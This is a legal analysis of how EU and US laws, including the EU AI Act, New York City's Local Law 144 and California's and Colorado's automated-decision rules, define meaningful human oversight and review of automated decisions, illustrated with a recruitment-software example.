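Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, states the aim of human oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This aim rules out some readings, but it is so broad that most disputes about how the rule applies recur in another form.

The oversight rules cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, border control and the filtering of job applications, so it would cover the software behind the 400 rejections. The duties do not apply to either group yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems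 and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

A company cannot avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends heavily on the use intended by the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), say a provider cannot claim an exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement does not change what the system is for. Article 14 therefore imposes a duty of human review but does not determine which systems the rules cover.

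The act's one small scope condition is in Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. One exemption covers software that looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and that the act sets no standard for what the human must do. Software that profiles people never qualifies, so few recruitment tools could use the exemption.

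### What providers and deployers must do

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify ones for the deployer to carry out.

The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the things listed in the table, which applies them to the recruitment software.

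| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider could supply | What still depends on the recruitment company |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for different kinds of applicant; an alert when rejections suddenly rise | Training, and time to look into an alert |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings in the instructions and on the screen | Caseload and targets |
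| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of each score beside the application itself | A reviewer who knows the job |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A "change" button as easy to use as the "confirm" button | Managers who do not penalise changes |
| Intervene or stop the system | A control that holds back all rejections | Permission to use it |

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. The act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and sets no maximum caseload. An authority that thought 400 files a day was too many would have to argue that a reviewer with 72 seconds per file lacks "necessary support".

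The act is far more precise about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The reason, given in Recital 73, is that an incorrect match has serious consequences. A textualist and a purposive judge would both reject a check in which the second person merely countersigns the first person's conclusion. They might disagree about two people who separately glance at the software's confidence score, because each has arguably verified something but neither is likely to catch a false match.

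This stricter rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do great harm.

### Which risk comes first

Article 14(2) excludes some purposes that people attach to human review. An enforcer could not easily use it to protect reviewers' jobs or to slow a process down for its own sake. But the "fundamental rights" it refers to include human dignity, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, so its aims can include respect for the person judged and a chance to contest the decision, as well as catching errors.

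These aims can conflict. Suppose a nurse overseeing a hospital's emergency triage software notices that it gives patients from one ethnic group too low a priority. Switching off the software would end the discrimination. But if the staff sort patients more slowly by hand, everyone waits longer, and some patients may be harmed.

A textualist would not rank the interests in "health, safety or fundamental rights", because the phrase contains no ranking. The provider must give the nurse the means to stop the system, and the act lets the nurse or the hospital decide when to use them. An authority that penalised a reasonable decision to stop the system, or to let it run, would be enforcing a priority that the legislature did not enact.

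A purposive judge would probably turn to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows limits on rights only if they are proportionate. The judge would compare how serious each harm was and ask whether the hospital had a less damaging option, such as keeping the software running while nurses rechecked the patients it had ranked too low. This proportionality test gives the hospital a way to reason about the conflict, but it doesn't rank the risks. The act as a whole also aims to promote the uptake of AI, as the European Commission notes, so a deployer could claim that its lenient reading was purposive too.

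### How effective is "effective"

A textualist would start from the structure of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires that people *can* effectively oversee the system, and paragraph 4 lists what they must be able to do "for the purpose of implementing" that requirement. On this reading, oversight is effective if a suitable person has those abilities. An authority would check whether the recruitment software's screen shows the application and whether the override works, but it would not require reviewers to catch a particular share of mistakes.

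A purposive reader would ask how much risk the oversight removes. Article 14(2) supports this reading because it aims oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. If the software wrongly rejected 40 applicants and reviewers with all the listed abilities usually found only four of them, a purposive authority would doubt that the design made oversight effective.

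Under either reading, the act sets no minimum share of mistakes that a review must catch. Taken literally, "minimise" could require a second and third reviewer for every file, but the act also limits the measures to what is proportionate. An authority could confidently condemn a review that catches four of 40 mistakes, but the text gives it little basis for deciding whether catching 25 is enough.

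Some systems also act too fast for a human to correct them in time. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, where someone may still be able to adjust the sensitivity in advance. Article 14 requires that systems be overseen "during the period in which they are in use". A strict textualist might say that setting limits beforehand is design, not oversight during use. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as a form of corrective control if the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise them. A purposive reader would probably accept that, since it may be the only kind of human control that reduces harm from such a system.

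### Whether "enable" means the overseer must succeed

In ordinary language, to enable someone to do something is to make them able to do it, whether or not they do it. A textualist would therefore not blame the provider when a reviewer who understands the score and has a working override button chooses to confirm everything. But the provider must succeed in making reviewers able to do their task. If trained reviewers cannot work out what the score means, even with a long manual, the provider has not enabled them to interpret it.

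A textualist could also cite the 2026 amendment, which rewrote a separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI and added that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 14 has no such disclaimer, so a textualist might infer that it demands more. The inference is fairly weak, because the legislature wrote the two provisions two years apart and did not change Article 14 in 2026.

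Laux and Ruschemeier give a more purposive answer. They reject the argument that a provider is not responsible for whether overseers are actually aware of their bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If nobody checks whether a warning works, they argue, that requirement becomes meaningless. On this view, the overseer need not succeed every time, but the provider must have evidence that its measures generally work. This seems the better reading because it gives "effectively" some force without making the provider answer for every careless mistake.

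### Who must deal with automation bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had cited experiments on automation bias in an opinion, but the recitals of the final act do not discuss it. Nor does the act mention algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to distrust a machine even when it is more accurate than a person.

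Article 14 requires only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer has far more influence over tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which also affect how far people defer to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that "competence, training, and support" include what overseers need to recognise the bias. They call this reading plausible rather than certain. A strict textualist could reply that the legislature named the bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26.

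The wording also affects what providers are likely to do. A provider could treat the duty as a requirement to put up a notice, which would not reduce a caseload of 400. Or it could design the software to warn that its results may be wrong, so that reviewers override it more often. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people wrongly judged, not the provider. They suggest that the legislature may have preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines, but the act does not state that preference.

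A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a fine of up to €15 million or three per cent of worldwide turnover. But a breach of the awareness duty is hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect authorities to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of the review, including the warnings overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

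Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, similarly argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but a regulator mostly sees procedures, such as who was given the job and what training they had. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A record of the clinicians' qualifications would not have revealed this problem.

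An authority may not even know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. This is a warning sign, but the overseer could still reasonably judge the selection fair, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios and the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer. If the overseer lets the selection stand, an authority can't tell from the numbers whether the overseer deferred to the machine or exercised sound judgement.

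Even if automation bias occurred, that would not show who was at fault. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that it could be evidence of a failure to enable awareness. But they also say it has many causes, and a provider with an excellent interface could blame the deployer's caseload. An authority would do better to investigate the provider and deployer together.

### Standards, guidelines and older systems

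Engineers may settle some of these questions before any court does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it in August as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Such a standard can cover screens and instructions, but it is less likely to limit how many files a recruiter's employee handles in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people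 work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence.

The timetable may limit what critics can change. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If a draft passes the comment stage, the two European standards bodies can publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, its first version could take effect with known faults.

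The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The draft on which systems count as high-risk does not explain what good oversight is. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments on that draft. The Commission plans separate guidelines on oversight, and the 2026 amendment requires them to cover deployers' duties under Article 26 as well as providers' duties under Article 14. The oversight guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But national governments must take them into account when setting penalties, so companies will have good reason to follow them.

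The late standards were one reason for postponing the oversight duties, which were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The delay also exempts more systems, because the act covers a system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, one unit sold lawfully before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A recruiter could buy a program in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and owe no oversight under Article 26, as long as the design had stayed the same. Most software changes often, so the dispute would be over which updates are "significant". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

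### Platform work and content moderation

Two other EU laws are more specific about the human's role. One is the Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, that organise people's work through software. Under Article 10, they must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with the workers' representatives involved. They must also have enough staff for effective oversight, with the authority to override the software. The directive protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so, whereas the AI Act addresses such pressure only by requiring that overseers have "authority" and "support".

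The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A textualist could accept a decision by an employee who has real power to refuse the software's proposal but approves it after a brief look. Article 11 gives the worker written reasons and a right to have the decision reviewed, so a purposive judge would expect the employee to have had their own reasons for it.

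Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act covers complaints about online platforms' moderation decisions, such as removing a post. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A textualist would give each phrase its own effect, so an expert who supervised the complaints system but took no part in individual decisions would not be enough. The article states no separate aim for the human, but it is part of a procedure for contesting the platform's first decision. A purposive reader would therefore expect someone to consider the user's objection, especially if software had removed the post.

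## US rules that turn on how much the machine counted

The EU AI Act covers recruitment software whether or not anyone reviews its output, but coverage under laws in New York City, California and Colorado depends on how much the output counted in the decision. An employer can therefore avoid these laws' duties by giving a person a larger role in the decision, or by overstating that role. None of the three laws explains what the person is there to achieve, and their regulators have set very different thresholds for coverage.

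### New York City's "substantially assist or replace"

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An independent auditor must test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law does not require anyone to review the output. Human judgement matters only in deciding whether the law applies, because a tool is not covered when people exercise enough judgement of their own.

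In everyday English, a score "substantially assists" a recruiter if it helps a lot. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a much narrower reading in April 2023, after two rounds of proposals. Its rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

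The test of relative weight can produce odd results. Suppose one employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent. The interview counts for more, so the law does not apply. Another employer gives the score 20 per cent and divides the rest equally among eight other criteria. The score outweighs each of them, so this employer needs an audit, although its software counts for half as much.

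A textualist could object that "substantially" describes how much a tool helps, not whether it outranks every other factor. A purposive reader would object more strongly, because the audits the law requires suggest it is meant to expose biased tools, and a biased score does more damage when it carries 40 per cent of the weight than when it carries 20. The rule's main merit is that an employer with a written scoring formula can tell whether its tool is covered. But a recruiter who glances at a score and then reads a CV has no formula, so the employer decides for itself which counted more.

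The city's rule clearly covers the score-checker, who relied on the score alone for 396 rejections. The quick reader assumed the software was right unless something stood out, so the score probably outweighed everything else. The company could still claim that its recruiters give the application the most weight, and it may have no document that proves otherwise.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, after enforcement had begun, for the published audits and notices that an applicant should be able to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Some of the others may have been breaking the law, used no such tool, or decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to keep the tool outside the rule. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which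 explanation applies.

Nearly all the audits that employers published showed impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and American regulators have long treated a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Wright and colleagues suggest that the employers' discretion may explain the good results, since an employer with a bad audit has a reason to conclude that the law did not require one.

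In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 16 people working with the law. Because the law left its central terms unclear, auditors, software vendors and employers defined them in practice.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. About three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. It is hard for applicants to complain, because an employer that decides the law does not apply also leaves out the notice that would have told them about the software.

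### How California moved from influence to involvement

California's privacy statute required the California Privacy Protection Agency to give people rights over businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology", but did not define the term. The agency's draft of late 2023 would have covered technology that merely helped to "facilitate human decisionmaking". Its formal proposal of November 2024 changed this to "substantially facilitate", meaning that a person used the output as "a key factor". The proposed regulations would still have applied to a recruiter who read every application carefully, as long as the technology's score was a key factor in the decision.

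The agency dropped this language in May 2025. The version it adopted later that year covers technology only if it replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, and defines "substantially replace" as using the technology's output without human involvement. The regulations count a reviewer as involved only if they meet three conditions: understanding, analysis and authority.

The agency thus changed its test from how much the machine influenced the decision to what the reviewer did. A tool whose score matches the outcome in nearly every case can now remain outside the regulations, provided that a competent reviewer analysed the other information each time and agreed with the score. The definition covers far fewer tools than the 2024 proposal, but its requirements for reviewers are quite strict.

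Business groups, some state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom had pressed the agency to scale back its plans. An economic assessment had put the first-year cost of the whole package, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, at about $3.5 billion. The agency explained the change largely on practical grounds, saying the narrower definition would be simpler for businesses to implement.

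This explains why the agency wanted to cover fewer tools, but not why it drew the line at human involvement. The agency says its definitions serve the statute's purpose of protecting privacy, yet the software processes the same personal information whether or not a recruiter opens the file afterwards. A purposive reader who took privacy as the only aim would struggle to explain why reviewed decisions are exempt, and so could not tell how careful the review must be. The three-part definition makes more sense as a guard against sham reviewers, and it is detailed enough that a court could apply it without deciding the rule's purpose.

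Businesses that already use a covered tool for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people about the tool beforehand, explain on request how it reached a result, and generally let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer the opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

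The regulations cover the score-checker's 396 rejections because nobody analysed the applications. If the hiring exception applies, however, those applicants get notice and an explanation but no right to avoid the software. The regulations don't cover the quick reader's rejections if a quick reading counts as analysis. The word "analyze" seems to mean more than skimming a page, so the company would be wise to have some evidence of what its reviewer looked for.

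### Colorado's test of "material influence"

Coverage under Colorado's act depends first on a tool's effect on the decision, so the act can apply even when a diligent person made that decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, an output "materially influence[s]" a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The definition excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

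If the act covers the recruitment software, the company must notify applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must also describe the part the tool played and explain the applicant's rights, which include correcting inaccurate personal data and asking for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have training, the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind the result. The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output.

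Neither this definition nor the section creating the right states what review is for, although the legislature did state an aim for the disclosures that follow a bad outcome. It wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". A textualist would not transfer that aim to the review. A purposive reader could look at the structure. The act places the right to review beside the right to correct data, grants review only on request, and pairs it with reconsideration. These features suggest that review is a way to contest a decision, although the ban on defaulting to the output also fits a concern with undetected errors.

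The drafting history is unlikely to add much about what a reviewer should achieve, because the legislature had the bill for only eleven days. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced it on 1 May and the legislature finished with it on 12 May.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's act sets a "significantly lower threshold" than California's regulations by covering any "non-de minimis factor". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) likewise describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". Suppose a hiring manager studies each finalist's score, interviews all of them and forms an independent view. California's regulations would not apply, but Colorado's act would if the scores had more than a trivial effect on the choice.

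### Two drafts of what counts as trivial

The act lets the attorney general clarify what "materially influence" means, including through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them.

The *trivial-impact standard* would have excused an output only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. An output could matter less than other factors and still not be trivial. The *substantial-factor standard* would have excused any output that was not a substantial factor, which could include one that counted for significantly less than the other evidence.

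Under both standards, an output such as a score or recommendation would be presumed to be a material influence if it met three conditions: it concerned the person being judged, the decision-maker reviewed it beforehand or the deployer used it to filter what the decision-maker saw, and it matched the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The law firm notes that the description fits most résumé-ranking software.

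An employer could rebut the presumption differently under each standard. Under the trivial-impact standard, it could show that the decision-maker never saw the output, decided against it, or recorded an independent judgement before seeing it. It could also show that a documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade average, had determined the outcome. Under the substantial-factor standard, the employer would show that there was an independent review of substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that the decision-maker had the authority and understanding to reach that outcome.

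Both drafts would presume that the software materially influenced 396 of the 400 rejections, because it recommended each one, the reviewer saw the recommendation, and the outcome matched. The presumption would not apply to the four the reviewer changed.

The score-checker's employer could not rebut the presumption under either draft, except perhaps where a fixed requirement decided the outcome. If 50 applicants lacked a required licence and the company always rejected such people, it could argue under the trivial-impact standard that the licence rule, rather than the score, decided those 50 cases.

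The quick reader's case depends much more on the choice of standard. Under the trivial-impact standard, the company would almost certainly lose, because the reviewer saw the recommendation first and assumed it was right. Under the substantial-factor standard, the company could argue that the reviewer read every application, knew the job well enough to judge, and had the authority to disagree, as the four changes showed. The department could reply that a person who trusts the software unless something stands out has let it play a substantial part. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also predicted that employers would escape the act more easily under the substantial-factor standard.

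The trivial-impact standard fits the statute better. "De minimis" ordinarily means trivial, so a factor can be more than de minimis without being substantial, and the legislature chose the lower of the two thresholds. The 2026 act also replaced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which used the higher-sounding threshold, applying to AI that was "a substantial factor" in a decision. A textualist would hesitate to use a regulation to bring back a phrase the legislature had just removed.

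One reply is that the 2024 act defined "substantial factor" broadly, to include any AI output that assisted in a decision and could alter it, so the legislature may not have repealed the term to lower the threshold. Another is that the 2026 act separately excludes "trivial" uses, which seems redundant if "de minimis" already means trivial. But legislators often repeat themselves for emphasis, and neither reply shows that "non-de minimis" means "substantial".

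The substantial-factor standard would also have made coverage under Colorado's act depend partly on the human reviewer, although the legislature had defined coverage by what the output did. The relevant considerations included whether the person reviewed other information, understood the subject and had the power to change the result. These are close to California's three conditions for human involvement, so a strong reviewer could have taken a tool outside Colorado's law much as in California.

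In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law also considered what happens when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The Court of Justice had faced a similar problem in *SCHUFA*, where it treated the company producing a decisive score as a decision-maker. The Department instead asked whether the employer should carry all of a deployer's duties, or whether the agency should have to help or take over some of them.

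### The rules adopted in November

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it contains something like a score or recommendation about a person and is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process".

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently examined substantial evidence besides the software's output. The employer can also show that this person had the necessary authority and expertise, and "had the time reasonably necessary". A decision that departed from the output also counts as evidence. Most of this comes from the substantial-factor draft, but neither August standard included the point about time.

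In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews candidates' work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The AI output "is still presumed to have had a Material Influence" because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut the presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". An employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate and considers no other evidence.

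This example addresses the weakness that Wright and colleagues found in New York, where an employer can quietly conclude that its recruiters, not its software, make the decisions. An employer in Colorado can reach the same conclusion, but needs evidence about the particular decision if the attorney general asks. A policy that recruiters always exercise their own judgement would not show that the manager read the work samples.

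The word "time" makes the quick reader's 72 seconds directly relevant, because the company would have to show that 72 seconds was reasonably enough for the judgement each application required. The four changes would help to prove that the reviewer had authority, but not that the reviewer formed an independent view of the other 396 applicants.

| Test | The score-checker's 396 rejections | The quick reader's 396 rejections |
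|---|---|---|
| New York City's rule | Covered, because the reviewer relied on the score alone | Covered if the score outweighed every other criterion, which the employer judges for itself |
| California's regulations | Covered, because nobody analysed the applications | Outside if the quick reading amounts to analysis |
| Colorado's trivial-impact draft | Covered, unless a documented requirement settled the case | Covered, with the same exception |
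| Colorado's substantial-factor draft | Covered | Arguable, because the reviewer looked at other information but leaned on the score |
| Colorado's adopted rules | Covered | Covered unless the employer proves an independent review with enough time |

To stay outside Colorado's law, an employer could hide scores until its recruiters have recorded their own judgements. The scores would then influence recruiters less, which is good if the law is meant to protect independent judgement. But employers buy such software to save time, and hiding the scores would remove much of that saving, so many will probably accept that the act covers them and concentrate on meeting its duties.

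### The purpose hidden in Colorado's review rules

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited suggestions for rules "consistent with the intent" of the act. For human review, the Colorado Department of Law had to supply most of that intent itself. Its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, drafted in August, described the purpose of the rules on consumer rights only as "to clarify and implement" the section that creates them.

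The draft's detailed requirements are more informative, and they suit a procedure for contesting decisions. The draft defined meaningful review as review that "could change the Adverse Outcome". Applicants had to be able to explain their objection and send evidence. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Employers had to protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers, and their replies had to give reasons specific to the evidence.

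The reviewer would then choose the kind of review that could change the outcome. In one of the draft's examples, software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations. Investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the software did not have that information. Running the software again would be useless, so the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In another example, the data is correct and the tenant has always paid on time, so the reviewer should examine whether the software malfunctioned.

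A third example is harder to reconcile with the act. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without a "substantive review of the underlying evidence". But the act requires a reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The department could answer that the credit score was the only relevant evidence. That answer fails if the customer claims that the score is based on someone else's debt, and a reviewer who looked only at the software would not have done what the act requires.

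The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had real power, but a reviewer could reverse decisions carelessly, and a careful reviewer may find that most decisions were right. If the rule is meant to let applicants contest decisions, a better sign is that the reviewer engaged with the applicant's objection. The draft helped show this by requiring a record of the reviewer's identity and training, when the review took place, the evidence available and a written justification for the result.

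According to Staney, the adopted rules give an employer ten days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete it. They also provide that AI "may not assist" in the review, a ban the statute does not mention. A textualist could defend the ban as part of the ordinary meaning of "human review", or object that the legislature listed the conditions for a valid review and left this one out. The purposive case for the ban is stronger, because a reviewer who uses a second program to check the first may defer to the second.

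The ban may be narrower than it sounds. The August draft applied it to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which the act defines to exclude tools that people use solely to translate, organise or summarise information for certain kinds of human review. A reviewer could probably use software to translate an applicant's letter, but not to recommend an answer to it. A summary that described the applicant as unreliable would be close to a recommendation. The draft also let a review consist of correcting the original software and running it again, which is in tension with the ban. A sensible reading would allow the corrected software to produce a new result but require a human to judge that result without the software's help.

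Employers owe this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, that depended on factors such as the harm to the person, the cost of review and the size of the employer. The employer had to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic human need, such as housing. A rejected job applicant would often not benefit from that presumption. If all 396 people asked for review, the company could argue that the reviews would cost too much, but it would need specific evidence.

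The disclosure rules may help those applicants as much as the review itself. The draft required an accurate description of the roles of the software and any human reviewer. A letter saying that a recruiter had reviewed the application would be false for everyone the score-checker rejected. The company would have to tell them that it relied on the score, which would give them a much better reason to ask for a human reviewer.

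### Objections to the rules and the suit against the law

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a revised draft of 6 October. The Chamber acknowledged some improvements but argued that several provisions still went "beyond the statutory text". It wanted the department to narrow the presumption of material influence to the statutory standard.

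The objection is weak if it is to having any presumption, since the act expressly authorises them. It is stronger if the presumption removes part of the statutory definition. The act requires an output to be more than trivial and to affect the outcome, whereas the presumption applies once the employer has seen the output. It would cover a manager who looked at a score and ignored it, until the employer produced evidence to rebut it. Because the employer can rebut the presumption, the rule changes who must prove influence but not what influence means. That seems a permissible way to clarify the act, particularly when only the employer knows how its managers decide.

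The same objection is stronger against some of the review rules, because the act does not mention independence from the first decision-maker or a ban on AI assistance. To defend these requirements as clarification, the department would have to connect them to the words "meaningful" and "human", or to the ban on defaulting to the output.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, took the opposite side. With the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, it urged the department to strengthen the rules, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October. New York's record gives some support to that position, because a threshold that employers apply to themselves, without having to explain the result, produced very few audits there.

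The Chamber and the department also disagreed about timing. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the department promised in its covering letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months' delay, a grace period or staged dates. The enacted statute gives companies some protection because it keeps the 60-day notice and chance to correct a violation until 2030.

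A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department also filed a complaint. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources*. The governor signed the act that replaced the 2024 law on 14 May.

Accounts differ on how much of the court's order is still in effect. KPA, a workplace safety and compliance firm, says the new act superseded the litigation's immediate practical effect. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended in October, and Staney reported on 3 December that the hold would last until two weeks after the judge rules. An order against enforcing the 2024 provisions does not obviously cover the provisions that replaced them, so whether it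 still applies depends on its exact terms.

The hold does not repeal the duties that begin on 1 January. For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance. If the court lifts the hold within that time and does not protect what companies did during it, the attorney general could still ask how a recruiter reached a rejection made in the law's first week.

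## US rules that reserve the decision to a qualified human

Some American rules require a certain kind of person to make a decision but don't specify how. For example, a rule may allow only a physician to deny a treatment, or require a cabinet secretary to set a price. These are review duties, so they apply even when software had little influence on the decision. Courts were interpreting such rules long before AI.

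### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The statute required a "full hearing" first. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence, which filled about 10,000 pages of transcript. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear".

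The Court allowed assistants to take, sift and analyse the evidence without the Secretary present, as long as the Secretary then considered it. It based this partly on the word "hearing" and partly on the purpose of a hearing, which was to make the person who decides weigh the evidence and be guided by it alone.

The Secretary later testified that he had "dipped into" the record to get its drift and had read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. In 1938 the Court struck down the order on the separate ground that the agents had no fair chance to learn the government's case and answer it. In 1941, ruling on a later order in the same dispute, it added that the agents' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary, because courts may not probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's.

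Under the 1936 and 1941 rulings, an official must consider the evidence, but the people affected usually cannot ask whether the official did, so a breach is very hard to prove. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questions if there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if the official had left no formal findings to explain the decision.

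That exception favours agencies that give written reasons, which software can now draft. A Nevada claimant might suspect that a referee had signed an AI-drafted unemployment ruling without reading the evidence. If Nevada's courts followed the federal approach, the claimant would need strong evidence of bad faith, because the ruling would contain a complete set of findings. A Virginia defendant would have even less chance of questioning a judge about how much thought went into adopting an AI tool's recommendation.

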